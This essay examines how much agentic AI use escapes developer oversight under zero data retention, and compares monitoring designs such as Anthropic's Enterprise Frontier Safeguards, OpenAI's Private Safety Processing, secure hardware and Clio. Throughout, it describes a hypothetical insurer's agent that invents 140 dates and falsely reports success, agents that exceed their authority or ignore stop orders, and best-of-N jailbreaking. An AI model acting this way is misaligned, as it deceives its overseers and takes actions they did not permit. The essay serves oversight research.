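No AI developer appears to publish the share of its agentic and high-stakes use that lies outside any reporting channel, or even the share of its traffic under zero data retention (ZDR). When OpenAI previewed a new safety system for ZDR customers in August 2026, it explained who was eligible for ZDR but not how many customers had it. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company expected its 30-day retention rule to be unpopular with "customers who have come to expect zero retention" and to endanger its business. This concern suggests that these customers are more than a few small accounts, but they could make up a tenth of Anthropic's traffic or half of it.

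Anthropic has published a good deal about how people use Claude, and those figures put some limits on the answer.

### What "outside" means

An email address always exists, so in one sense nothing is outside every channel. It helps to separate three conditions:

- Use is *unreadable* if the developer cannot read the transcript afterwards, because it never stored one or because a cloud provider or customer holds it.
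- Use is *buttonless* if the person looking at the output has no control in the product that sends it to the developer.
- Use is *unwatched* if no person reads what the model wrote or did.

In this section, use counts as outside any reporting channel if nobody is watching it, because then nobody can report a problem. If the use is also unreadable, the developer cannot find the problem later by searching its own records. It will learn of the problem only if an automated check catches it or someone traces damage back to the model.

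| Example | Can the developer read it later? | Is there a button? | Does anyone read the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee chats with Claude Enterprise | Yes, under limited conditions | Yes, unless the employer removed it | Yes |
| A programmer uses Claude Code under ZDR | No, unless a classifier flags it | Almost certainly not | Usually |
| A policyholder chats with an insurer's assistant under ZDR | No, unless a classifier flags it | Only if the insurer adds one, and it goes to the insurer | Yes, the policyholder |
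| An insurer's agent edits records overnight on standard API terms | For up to 30 days | No | No |
| The same agent runs under ZDR | No, unless a classifier flags it | No | No |

The lack of a report button matters least of the three, because a determined person can find another way to report. It is also the easiest to estimate, since almost all API use lacks a button, apart from coding tools such as Claude Code that the AI developer designed itself.

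### How much use is agentic or unwatched?

The best public data come from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports in which the company uses Claude to sort samples of conversations by task. The API samples cover Anthropic's first-party API, meaning traffic that reaches Claude directly through Anthropic.

In the September 2025 edition, Anthropic found that 77% of API transcripts showed automation, in which the customer mostly hands over a whole task. Only 12% showed augmentation, in which a person works with Claude to refine something or to learn. The split was nearly even in Anthropic's consumer app. But automation isn't the same as agentic use. A program that sends Claude a document to translate is automating a task, but Claude uses no tools and takes no series of actions.

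For the next edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled traffic from November 2025 and found that automation still dominated API use. Computing and mathematical tasks made up 46% of the sample, and one record in ten involved correcting software errors. Office and administrative tasks had risen three percentage points to 13%, which Anthropic took as a sign that businesses were automating routine work such as managing email, processing documents and updating customer records. The invented insurer's overnight agent would belong in this group, as would many other agents whose work nobody checks line by line.

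Anthropic's study of agent autonomy comes closer to measuring unwatched use. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls from the public API, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way and 27% did not. The study had limited information about human involvement, so 27% is a rough estimate for agents on the API in late 2025 and early 2026, and it could be too high or too low.

Anthropic sampled only tool calls, so the study cannot establish what share of all API traffic is agentic.

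Anthropic also found that 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. Restricted permissions can prevent damage, but they don't ensure that anyone is there to see and report it. For example, an agent that is allowed to edit claims but not pay them can still enter 140 wrong dates without anyone seeing it happen.

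Even when a person is involved, they may see little of the work. New Claude Code users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concluded that they were still supervising but had stopped checking each step. This is a sensible way to use a coding agent, but users who step in only when they notice something wrong will miss problems that look normal.

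In the June 2026 edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) compared how people used Claude to write a blog post or article across its products. The median conversation in chat and Cowork took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session contained a single human prompt. The person presumably read the finished article in both cases, but had much less chance in Claude Code to notice how Claude had produced it.

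These figures probably understate how much agents do alone today. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns in Claude Code (the 99.9th percentile) nearly doubled in length to more than 45 minutes, though the median turn stayed at around 45 seconds. In the spring edition of the index, Anthropic (2026) reported that coding work was still moving from its chat app to more automated work on the API. By June it described Claude sessions in general as increasingly made up of long-running agentic tasks.

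### Traffic missing from the data

Anthropic doesn't say in the main text of its agent study whether the sample includes customers with ZDR. The sample probably excludes them, because Anthropic stores almost none of their text. Anthropic could in principle have classified their requests for research as they passed through, but it doesn't describe doing so.

The Economic Index leaves out most use through cloud providers. PPC Land, a trade publication, notes that the first-party API is distinct from Claude on platforms such as Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. A bank that uses Claude only through Bedrock would therefore not appear in the index. Some products, such as Copilot, use Claude through both the first-party API and cloud platforms, so the index could cover at most part of their use.

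To protect individual customers' privacy, Anthropic dropped groups of similar actions from its agent study if they came from too few customers or involved too few tool calls. An unusual and dangerous use by one bank or government agency would therefore not appear in the published results.

The detailed research on Claude Code has a different gap. One of these studies, by Anthropic, covers only interactive sessions, with a person at the keyboard (about 400,000 sessions from some 235,000 people). A company can also have Claude Code run by itself, for instance every time a programmer submits new code, and those runs are the most likely to go unwatched.

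We can calculate how much the missing traffic could matter. Suppose a dataset covers a share *s* of all the traffic of interest, and a share *p* of the covered traffic is unwatched. The covered traffic then contributes *sp* to the overall unwatched share. The missing traffic could add anything from 0, if all of it is watched, to 1 − *s*, if none of it is. The overall unwatched share therefore lies between *sp* and *sp* + (1 − *s*).

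If Anthropic's 27% came from a dataset that covered 80% of agentic use, the overall share would be between about 22% and 42%. If the dataset covered only half, the range would be 13.5% to 63.5%. A million tool calls are enough to estimate the share precisely in the traffic Anthropic sampled, but ten million more from the same customers would not narrow these ranges, because they would add no information about other customers.

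### How much agentic use is under ZDR?

Even if a developer published what share of its requests are agentic and what share are under ZDR, the overlap would remain uncertain. If 60 of every 100 requests were agentic and 50 were under ZDR, at least 10 would have to be both, because the two groups add up to 110. As many as 50 could be both, if every ZDR request were agentic.

In general, if a share *a* of traffic is agentic and a share *z* is under ZDR, the overlap lies between max(0, *a* + *z* − 1) and min(*a*, *z*). The overlap would be *a* × *z*, or 30% in this example, if customers' choice of ZDR were independent of whether they ran agents, but there is no reason to assume that it is.

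The same calculation works for any two kinds of use. The table applies it to Anthropic's two published figures, using several assumed values for the unknown ZDR share. The unwatched figure describes tool calls and the automated figure describes transcripts, so the ZDR share must be a share of tool calls in the first case and of transcripts in the second.

| Assumed ZDR share | Unwatched and under ZDR, if 27% of tool calls are unwatched | Automated and under ZDR, if 77% of transcripts are automated |
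|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0–10% | 0–10% |
| 25% | 0–25% | 2–25% |
| 50% | 0–27% | 27–50% |
| 75% | 2–27% | 52–75% |

If the 27% figure held for all of Anthropic's API traffic, unwatched tool calls under ZDR could make up at most 27% of all tool calls, even if every customer had ZDR. Their share could be close to zero unless ZDR covered more than 73% of tool calls. For automated use, the minimum share rises above zero at much lower ZDR coverage. If half of all transcripts were under ZDR, at least 27% of all transcripts would be both automated and under ZDR.

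However, both columns assume that the published figures describe traffic with and without ZDR. If Anthropic left ZDR customers out of its samples, as it probably did, the 27% and the 77% describe only its other customers. The overlap could then be anywhere from zero to *z*. If half of all tool calls were under ZDR, for example, all of those calls might be unwatched, or none of them. Narrowing the range would require knowing how ZDR customers use the model.

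Adding conditions weakens the lower limit further. For three shares *a*, *z* and *u*, the smallest possible overlap is max(0, *a* + *z* + *u* − 2). If 60% of traffic is agentic, 50% is under ZDR and 40% is unwatched, all three could occur together in anywhere from 0% to 40% of traffic.

Some evidence suggests that the share is nearer the high end of the range. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers ZDR for consumer chat, where someone nearly always reads the answer, so ZDR is concentrated in the parts of their business where agents are common. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's study, and GitHub and Cursor both have ZDR agreements for at least some of their users. Cognition and Factory, two companies that sell coding agents, told Anthropic that keeping customers' code private was essential to their products.

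Within the API, the connection between agentic use and ZDR is less clear. Some services that developers host for agents don't qualify for ZDR, so some agentic work has to happen outside it. A company careful enough to negotiate ZDR may also be more careful about letting agents run alone. So agentic use and ZDR probably overlap more than chance would predict across all use of these models, but perhaps not within API traffic alone.

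A developer's API revenue is a poor substitute for the missing figures. It includes customers with standard retention, and a customer that makes light use of an expensive model may pay as much as one that runs a cheap model all day. For coding tools with a privacy setting, such as Cursor, the number of users who turn it on would be more useful, but a few heavy users can generate most of the traffic.

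The ZDR share also changes over time and differs between models. After imposing its retention rule on Covered Models, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 under ZDR until its replacement system was ready. The rule never applied to the Opus line, which handled 54% of Claude Code sessions and 10% of chat and Cowork conversations in the June index.

A developer could answer much of this question without reading any conversations. It knows which accounts have ZDR, and its servers must recognize tool calls to return them properly. It could count tool calls as they pass, discard the text as usual, and publish the share that came from ZDR accounts. Unsupervised use would be harder to count, because the developer cannot see whether someone checks the work afterwards. It could still get an incomplete count, which would be better than none, by asking deployers to mark requests from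 software that runs unattended.

### Why incidents may be distributed differently

The share of incidents outside any reporting channel could be much larger or smaller than the share of use there. Suppose 10% of tasks are both unwatched and unreadable. If something went wrong in those tasks four times as often as in the rest, they would account for about 31% of incidents. If things went wrong only a quarter as often, because companies left only simple jobs unattended, they would account for less than 3%.

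Anthropic's data give some reason to expect more trouble where fewer people are watching. A human appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler, so the share without apparent human involvement was about two and a half times as large on the complex tasks. A model has more opportunities to misread its instructions on long, complex tasks, and its mistakes are harder to spot afterwards.

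Anthropic sampled individual tool calls, so an agent that makes 500 small edits to a program counts 500 times, while one that makes a single bank transfer counts once. Anthropic acknowledges that this gives too much weight to work with many steps, such as coding. A deployment that could do great harm in one step may barely appear in the sample.

Only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This is Anthropic's most reassuring figure, but it has the same weakness, because a small share of actions can affect a large share of tasks. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a task with 100 tool calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one. They surely cluster in certain kinds of work, so most tasks would contain none and some would contain many.

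A reversible action can also do lasting harm if nobody reverses it in time. The hypothetical insurer could restore its 140 altered dates from a backup, but it had already wrongly rejected at least one claim.

### Banks, hospitals and law firms

Anthropic's Economic Index is a poor guide to how much AI use is high-stakes. In September 2025, business and financial operations made up 3% of the API sample, and neither health care nor law was among the eight largest occupational groups. But Anthropic sorts conversations by type of task, not by the customer's industry, so an agent that repairs a bank's payment software counts as computing, as does one that repairs a hobbyist's game.

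Anthropic discussed its replacement for ZDR with every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system, and with a quarter of the Fortune 100. This suggests strong demand among the biggest companies for control over who sees their data. How much of their traffic is unreadable today is still unclear, because ZDR may cover only some of a bank's teams, and the bank may keep its most sensitive work away from these models altogether. One participant said the new safeguards would let it use AI in regulated parts of its business where it previously could not. The amount of high-stakes use that Anthropic's staff cannot read may grow as companies adopt the safeguards.

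Banks are better placed than most companies to notice when an agent misbehaves. They have long monitored their employees for fraud and other insider threats, and Anthropic says banks now want help extending that monitoring to agents. A bank might well catch an agent that exceeded its authority, even if the bank then couldn't send Anthropic the transcript for confidentiality reasons.

Health care is more mixed because hospitals don't always need ZDR, so some of their traffic may be readable. Anthropic has separate rules about which configurations these customers may use with its most capable models. Anthropic's agent study included some medical traffic, such as a group of tool calls in which agents retrieved patients' records and displayed them to the user who had asked. On a scale from 1 to 10, Claude gave this group an average of 4.4 for risk, among the highest in the study, but only 3.2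 for autonomy. Agents that traded cryptocurrency by themselves averaged 7.7 for autonomy. If the medical records were real, someone was probably looking at the screen when they appeared and could have noticed if the agent had opened the wrong patient's file.

Law firms are probably an extreme case of use where people read the model's output but the developer cannot. ZDR appears to be common among them, and a company that supplies legal teams told Anthropic that its clients consider confidentiality "nonnegotiable". But a lawyer normally has to read a document before filing it, and has the training and a strong professional reason to catch errors.

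Someone who reads an agent's output can still miss a problem in it. Anthropic notes that software is comparatively easy to check because a programmer can run it and see whether it works. In law, medicine and finance, checking an agent's output may take a lot of effort. A lawyer who asks an agent to summarize 3,000 contracts will read the summary, but may never discover, and so never report, that the agent skipped 200 of them.

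### Classified government work

Court filings have made the US military's use of Claude the best-documented case of a developer that cannot see what its model does. In early 2026, the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop two restrictions on the military's use of Claude. Anthropic sued, and both sides had to explain how much access the company has.

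The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists the relevant facts as undisputed. Since March 2025, the department has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. Its limited monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything or change how the model behaves. Anthropic therefore learns even less than under ordinary ZDR, where it has the classifier results.

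Anthropic told a federal appeals court in April that it has no visibility into Claude once the Pentagon has deployed it and cannot shut it down, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The company added that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them.

As of January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for this work allowed the department to use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. In both uses, a model might make many decisions without anyone reviewing each one. Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. Its restrictions exist only in the contract, however, and the court noted that Anthropic has no technical way to enforce them. If the department or one of its contractors broke them, Anthropic would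 have to learn of it from someone else.

The court's order does not establish how much of this use is unwatched. Intelligence analysts may read everything Claude writes for them. Classification also does not rule out all reporting, since Anthropic holds a Top Secret facility clearance that lets it support classified projects. In principle, an official could discuss an incident with cleared Anthropic employees. The official would still have to notice the problem and decide that Anthropic needed to know, and might have to go through the company that runs the platform.

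One episode shows that reports from government customers can reach the developer. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic learned about the refusals and worked with the government and its partners to fix them. Refusals are among the easiest failures to notice, because the user doesn't get what they asked for.

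Anthropic told the court that, apart from the dispute over restrictions, it had "only ever received positive feedback about Claude's performance" from its government customers. Those customers may have been satisfied, but the feedback would have been just as positive if Claude had left an inconvenient report out of an intelligence summary and no analyst had noticed.

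## Can misbehavior be detected without the developer keeping the conversations?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each designed a system that searches a business's conversations for signs of harm without letting the developer's employees read them. Ordinary zero data retention (ZDR) allows automated checks on single requests, but the developer has usually discarded one request by the time the next arrives. Both companies wanted to check many requests together, but many of their customers did not want them to keep the text.

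### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic first tried keeping the text, and on June 9, 2026, it began requiring 30-day retention for its Covered Models on every platform that offers them. The change affected only organizations with ZDR. Anthropic gave the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords the same forbidden request until one version gets through. A classifier that judges each version separately may miss the successful one, but anyone who sees the whole series can tell what the attacker is doing. Espionage and data extortion can also stretch over many requests.

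By default, no employee of the company could open the stored conversations. If an automated system flagged one, a small group of approved reviewers could read it, and each access went into a log that the reviewers could not alter.

Many regulated customers still found this hard to accept. After consulting more than 100 companies, Anthropic reported that a business that gives a new vendor custody of its data has to notify its own customers and update its contracts. Many of these companies must also follow rules about who may see privileged legal documents, non-public information or drug-safety reports, and their own staff already have the training and clearance to do so. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* concludes that customers accepted review but objected to who would do it. It also notes that Anthropic argued for storing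 data for "a meaningful period of time" but did not show that this had to be 30 days.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI was the first to propose an alternative. On August 19, it previewed Private Safety Processing, which it presented as a way to keep offering ZDR as its models become more capable. The customer's prompts and outputs stay on infrastructure the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing a version in which it stores them, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have. In both versions, automated systems look for patterns across related interactions.

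If they find one, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to enforce its policies against the customer, but its staff cannot open the conversation. The customer investigates using its own records and can send OpenAI relevant material to appeal a decision, explain legitimate work or help investigate abuse.

In August, OpenAI was testing the system with early customers. It planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September, but it is unclear whether the company kept to that schedule. A white paper would be useful because, in its preview, OpenAI did not explain how an automated system can read text when the company's staff have no key to it.

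### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On September 1, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). According to The Stack, customers can now store the retained data in their own cloud accounts, where Anthropic's systems can still monitor it. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, describes the change as a retreat after pushback from enterprises. The title is slightly overstated, because customers still have to retain the data.

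EFS was not ready in September, so Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 under ZDR in the meantime. For those customers, Anthropic went back to the single-request checks it had called insufficient when it introduced the 30-day rule. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic opened EFS to eligible customers in a public beta on November 23.

Suppose the invented insurer joins the beta and uses Claude through Anthropic's own platform. Its software sends requests and receives answers as before. Anthropic then sends the prompts and outputs, which its technical documentation calls Sealed Safety Data, to the insurer's storage account with Amazon or Google. The insurer encrypts the data with its own key, decides who has access and keeps an access log. Anthropic's automated systems analyze a rolling window of the traffic, comparing activity across sessions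 and accounts. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer, and that their staff cannot review the stored text.

When the automated systems detect a possible threat, they create a Safety Case, a record that contains no prompts or responses. The insurer's security team can retrieve the case from storage or through an API and add it to the software that collects their other security alerts. Someone on the team then has to find the matching transcripts and work out what happened.

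Amazon runs these safeguards for customers who use Claude through Bedrock, and Google runs them for the version of Claude it manages. The data stays within the cloud provider's environment, so Anthropic does not operate the detection in these deployments. Support for Microsoft's Foundry service is planned but not yet available.

The table compares the arrangements with all the privacy options turned on. Under EFS, a customer can choose separately whether to use its own storage, hold its own keys and exclude Anthropic's human reviewers.

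| Arrangement | Where the text is | Who can read it | Who receives the flag | What the model developer learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day rule, direct access | Anthropic | Approved Anthropic reviewers, as well as the customer if it kept a copy | Anthropic | The flag and, after review, the conversation |
| Private Safety Processing, customer storage | The customer's infrastructure | The customer | The customer and OpenAI | Category and severity |
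| Private Safety Processing, OpenAI storage | OpenAI's infrastructure, under the customer's keys | The customer | The customer and OpenAI | Category and severity |
| EFS operated by Anthropic | The customer's cloud account | The customer | The customer | What the customer reports; any automatic signal is unclear |
| EFS operated by Amazon or Google | The customer's cloud account | The customer | The customer | Probably only what the customer or cloud provider reports |

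### Longer records, with gaps

EFS could give a business better records than it had under ZDR. The insurer in the earlier example deleted its agent's transcripts after 30 days and received the first complaint in the seventh week. Anthropic requires 30 days of retention for Covered Models, but The Stack reports that EFS customers store the data under their own retention policies. Both can be true if 30 days is the minimum, in which case an insurer that chose 90 days would still have the transcripts when the policyholder complained.

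The transcripts may not include everything an investigator needs. Anthropic normally gives customers only a summary of the model's reasoning. It does not specify in its data retention overview whether Sealed Safety Data contains the original reasoning or the same summary.

Keeping the records in the customer's account also creates a weakness. An agent that manages a company's cloud storage may have permission to delete files, and if the company sets its access rules carelessly, those files could include the record of the agent's own actions. The company can prevent this by giving its agents no access to the safety data. A separate access log would help investigators notice a deletion.

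Some hosted services do not work under the new arrangement. Anthropic's batch service rejects new jobs, and Claude Managed Agents does not run sessions on Anthropic's side. An insurer that relied on Managed Agents would have to run its agent elsewhere, and Anthropic would lose the transcript it had been keeping to provide that service. But Anthropic does not block every ineligible feature. If a programmer uploads a document through the Files API, Anthropic keeps it until someone deletes it or it expires, even if the organization uses EFS.

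The arrangement also leaves out some ZDR traffic, because Anthropic's retention requirement applies only to its most capable models. A business that uses Claude Opus under Legacy ZDR can keep the older safeguards, which screen requests one at a time.

### What Anthropic receives

In September, Anthropic said that EFS flags go directly to customers, whose people "take it from there". It did not mention having a signal comparable to OpenAI's category and severity. But according to Abdullahi, the customer's security team reviews flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic.

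It is unclear what such a report has to contain, when it is due and whether a customer can decline to send one. A customer might satisfy a simple reporting rule by writing "confirmed misuse, account closed", which would give Anthropic nothing to study. A useful report about misbehavior would have to include the model version, the instructions and a description of what the model did, preferably with an edited transcript.

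Anthropic might also receive some information automatically. Under ordinary ZDR, it keeps classifier results to enforce its usage policy. EFS adds monitoring across requests to the existing checks on single requests, so Anthropic may still keep the results of those single-request checks. Without reading any conversations, it could also count the Safety Cases that its own systems create. However, it may do neither, and on Bedrock the systems that create the cases belong to Amazon.

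Anthropic's documentation also leaves it unclear whether the company can keep text flagged under EFS. Anthropic says there that it may keep a flagged chat or session for up to two years, even with ZDR. The same page lists EFS as a form of ZDR, so the exception appears to apply. That is hard to reconcile with Pogorelec's account that Anthropic retains no copy after the transfer to the customer's storage. Perhaps Anthropic can keep what a classifier flags during a request but not what the later monitoring flags. A bank that has promised its clients that no vendor will hold their data needs the contract to settle this.

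OpenAI's arrangement gives the developer a clearer starting point, because OpenAI can act against a customer based on a signal and so presumably knows which customer to ask for more information. The customer may have a strong reason to answer. If its agent broke into a database without permission, the customer might have to share part of the transcript to convince OpenAI that the model had exceeded its instructions and that no employee had ordered an attack.

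OpenAI designed this route for appeals, but it could also be useful for reporting misbehavior. The staff handling the appeal would have to recognize that the explanation matters to the people who train the model, and pass it on to them. If they only restored the customer's access and closed the case, the report would end much as the insurer's ticket did.

### Which misbehavior would trigger a flag?

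The new systems cover some misbehavior, but mostly the kinds that resemble an attack.

In September, Anthropic gave autonomous misbehavior, including agents that act destructively on their own, as one reason for more monitoring. But the signals it listed covered only stolen credentials and work on cyber or biological weapons. By November, the description had widened. Pogorelec reports that EFS can help identify agents that act beyond their users' intentions, such as one that exploits software vulnerabilities to get into an internal database or an outside system.

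Monitoring for cyberattacks can naturally be extended to misbehaving agents. A request that probes a server for weaknesses looks suspicious whether a criminal ordered it or an agent chose it while trying to finish an ordinary task. The case for examining requests together is strong in both situations. Anthropic's September threat report described an attack on about 50 organizations in which the AI agent behind it passed parts of the work to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A misbehaving agent could divide its work the same way, and each request might look harmless.

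A monitor could detect OpenAI's example, an agent that ignores an order to stop, if it processes the order and the later actions together. OpenAI also wants its system to help keep agents within their intended authority. But OpenAI gave these as examples of risks and did not publish a list of alert categories with them, so it is unclear whether the system has a category for an agent that ignores an order or would report it as some kind of misuse.

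Neither company has promised to detect deception in ordinary work. When the insurer's agent invented its 140 dates, it didn't steal credentials or exploit a vulnerability, because it already had permission to edit the database. A monitor for cyberattacks would probably flag nothing, even if it scanned every request from that night.

To catch the false report, a monitor would have to compare the agent's final message with what the agent had found in the documents. AI models can attempt this comparison, and the transcript contains much of the evidence, but they would also raise false alarms because an agent may have a good reason for a change that looks invented. The insurer is better placed than Anthropic to run this check because it can consult the original claims and knows which edits it wanted.

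Customers can already add some checks, though the available tools mostly serve other purposes. Anthropic's *Inference hooks* (2026) introduced a way for Claude Enterprise customers to inspect prompts and tool responses on their own security server, which allows or denies the text before it reaches the model. This can stop an employee from pasting a secret document into a chat, but it is a poor safeguard against a destructive command because the server inspects the tool's response after the tool has acted. A customer could adapt the checks to look for signs of misbehavior in earlier steps, but Anthropic would not learn from a denial alone that its model had done something wrong.

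### When only the customer knows

Flagging the problem to the customer makes sense as an emergency measure. The customer can revoke the agent's access, restore a database or call the employee whose credentials may have been stolen. Anthropic cannot do these things inside the customer's systems, and waiting for an Anthropic reviewer could make the damage worse.

The customer also knows facts that may explain the flag. A model that scans a company's servers for weaknesses could be attacking them or carrying out a test that the company ordered. Anthropic acknowledges that human reviewers help by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms. Under EFS, the customer has to provide those reviewers.

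Investigating a monitor's alerts could take a lot of work even if the monitor is accurate. If a bank's agents run a million sessions a month and ten of them are dangerous, a monitor that catches all ten but wrongly flags one harmless session in 10,000 will produce about 110 cases, of which only 9% will be real. A large bank has the staff to investigate them all. A smaller company may start closing cases quickly, especially if most previous alerts were mistakes.

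The developer then does not see the flagged conversation and may not learn whether the flag was correct. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not use the stored data to train models or classifiers. That protects customers, but improvements to the monitor must come from tests, other traffic or customer reports.

Correcting the model is even harder. The insurer can restrict its own agent, but only the developer can change the training that led the agent to invent dates, and the developer may not know about the problem.

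A category and a severity would help the developer only if the categories separated misbehavior from misuse. A developer might receive about 1,000 signals of unauthorized access every month, most of them caused by attackers or authorized security work. If a new model then began breaking into systems without instructions, it might add 40 signals. When signals arrive independently at a steady average rate, the monthly total typically varies by about 32, the square root of 1,000, through chance alone, so an increase of 40 would be easy to miss.

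If the developer put agents that exceed their instructions in a separate category, and that category usually had 20 signals a month, the count would typically vary by only four or five, so an extra 40 would stand out immediately. Real counts vary more because customers add agents and attackers target many companies at once, but a separate category would still make an increase easier to notice. The developer could also compare the rate per million requests before and after it releases a new model.

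The monitor would have to determine whether a person had asked for the forbidden action in order to classify the signals correctly. It may be able to do this when the transcript includes the instructions. If a deployer's software rewrites the instructions or omits part of them, the customer may need to investigate and correct the category. Even a short standard response, with choices such as "a person requested this", "the model exceeded its instructions" and "false alarm", would give the developer more information than an unexplained flag.

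Even an accurate count would not show why the model misbehaved. Anthropic's researchers changed their view of the cybersecurity incidents after rerunning the models from points in the original transcripts. A customer would have to share the transcript or run such experiments itself.

Sending flags only to customers is also a problem when the customer is responsible for the misuse. A criminal organization that obtained access under a false name would receive an alert about its own attack. Limiting the system to approved customers reduces this risk. OpenAI's signal addresses it more directly because OpenAI can enforce its policies without the customer's cooperation.

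### Secure hardware

Both companies promise that automated systems can read the stored conversations but their employees cannot. A customer has to trust that the developer runs only the program it described. An employee who could change that program might make it copy the conversations as well as search them.

Secure hardware can give the customer some technical assurance. In confidential computing, a processor runs a program in a protected area of memory that the machine's operator normally cannot read. In remote attestation, the processor produces a signed statement that identifies the exact software it has loaded. A monitoring system could use the two together in the following way:

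1. The customer, or an auditor it trusts, examines the monitoring program and approves a particular version.
2. The processor loads the program and signs a fingerprint of it.
3. The customer's key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the approved version.
4. If they match, the service releases the key to the protected program.
5. The program decrypts the conversations, searches them and sends out only the permitted signal.

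If someone alters the program, its fingerprint changes and the key service withholds the key. This protection is stronger than a written rule against employees reading the data. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali argues that such methods can provide auditable guarantees and support strong safeguards without routine human access. Tetali leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, which works on this kind of infrastructure.

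With these methods, the customer still depends on the company that made the processor and on the auditor who approved the program. If a developer has to fix a classifier urgently, the new version has a new fingerprint, and each customer may need to approve it before the monitor can run again. Automatic approval would be faster but would give the customer less control. Tetali lists software updates as an unsolved problem, along with trust boundaries, operational tradeoffs, appeals and incidents.

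Secure hardware keeps unauthorized people from reading a conversation, but the developer and the customer still need to agree on when someone may read it. If a customer disputes a flag and nobody at the developer can see the text, the developer has to accept the customer's account, rely on the monitor or ask for a transcript.

The same hardware could make it possible again to review some past conversations. If a developer discovered that its model reports failed checks as passed, it could write a program to search for that behavior. Customers could approve the program and let it search the transcripts they already store. The program would return the number of likely cases at each company, and the developer could ask the companies with the most cases for examples.

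In their announcements, OpenAI and Anthropic described monitoring for patterns of harm but did not offer a general search for newly discovered model faults. They would need customers' permission to run one. The search could cover only the period for which customers had kept records, and the developer would need examples to check whether its program had counted correctly.

### Summaries that hide individual conversations

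Anthropic has a different method, called *Clio*, for finding patterns in large numbers of conversations (Tamkin, McCain, Handa and colleagues, 2024). Claude extracts features such as the topic from each conversation. Clio then groups similar conversations, and Claude describes each group, leaving out private details. Clio discards groups that are too small and arranges the rest into broader themes, so researchers can study the groups without reading the conversations.

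Monitors for known dangers require someone to define those dangers in advance, but Clio can reveal patterns researchers weren't looking for. Anthropic used it to find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. No single conversation looked like a violation, but the similarity of the prompts across accounts revealed the operation.

Whether the system reveals misbehavior depends heavily on which features it extracts. If Claude records only the topic, the insurer's agent may be hard to find in a large group labeled "correcting insurance records". If Claude also records whether an agent's final report matched its actions, researchers might find a group of false reports. But Claude would first have to recognize the mismatch, and it may make the same mistake as the model it is checking.

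Clio's privacy protections remove rare cases, as in Anthropic's study of agents, so Clio is better suited to detecting common faults than a dangerous act that happens three times a year. Researchers can lower the minimum group size to include more of these cases, but then it becomes easier to connect a description to a particular customer.

Clio does not by itself solve the problem of access to ZDR traffic, because a program must read each conversation before it can be summarized. A developer could run that program as each request passes through or on transcripts in the customer's storage. The second approach would fit the new systems well, especially with secure hardware, and customers could inspect a summary before sending it. The developer would still need a real example to investigate an unfamiliar failure.

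### Sharing logs and flaw reports

A customer that finds an example of misbehavior needs a good way to share it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues, 2025) proposes standard reports for flaws in general-purpose AI systems. It also calls for disclosure programs that accept a wide range of flaws and protect good-faith researchers from legal threats, and for shared infrastructure to distribute reports of flaws that affect several companies to everyone who needs them.

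A standard form with fields for the model version, the circumstances and the steps to reproduce the failure could have helped the insurer's engineer, because the support agent would not have had to request these details one at a time. Sharing reports would also help when insurers report the same fault to different companies, because someone who received all the reports could recognize that they described the same model.

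The proposal is mainly about outside researchers, who often find flaws they can reproduce. A business that sees a failure once may be unable to reproduce it. It can try the task with invented customer records and send those to the developer if the model repeats the behavior. If the failure depends on confidential details, the business has to decide whether it can remove enough information to protect its customers without removing what causes the failure.

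*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) addresses this second problem more directly. It distinguishes causes in the AI system itself, such as its training data, from causes in its surroundings, such as hidden instructions on a web page. It also considers failures in how the agent understood or carried out a request. To tell these apart, investigators may need activity logs, information about the agent's tools, and documentation of the system or access to it. The paper recommends that developers and deployers keep specified information and share it with investigators on request.

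In the insurer's case, the developer has the model and knows how it was trained. The insurer has the claims, the tool results and the database's history of changes. EFS would help the insurer keep the conversation, but the insurer would still have to save its database records and record which version of its instructions the agent had used.

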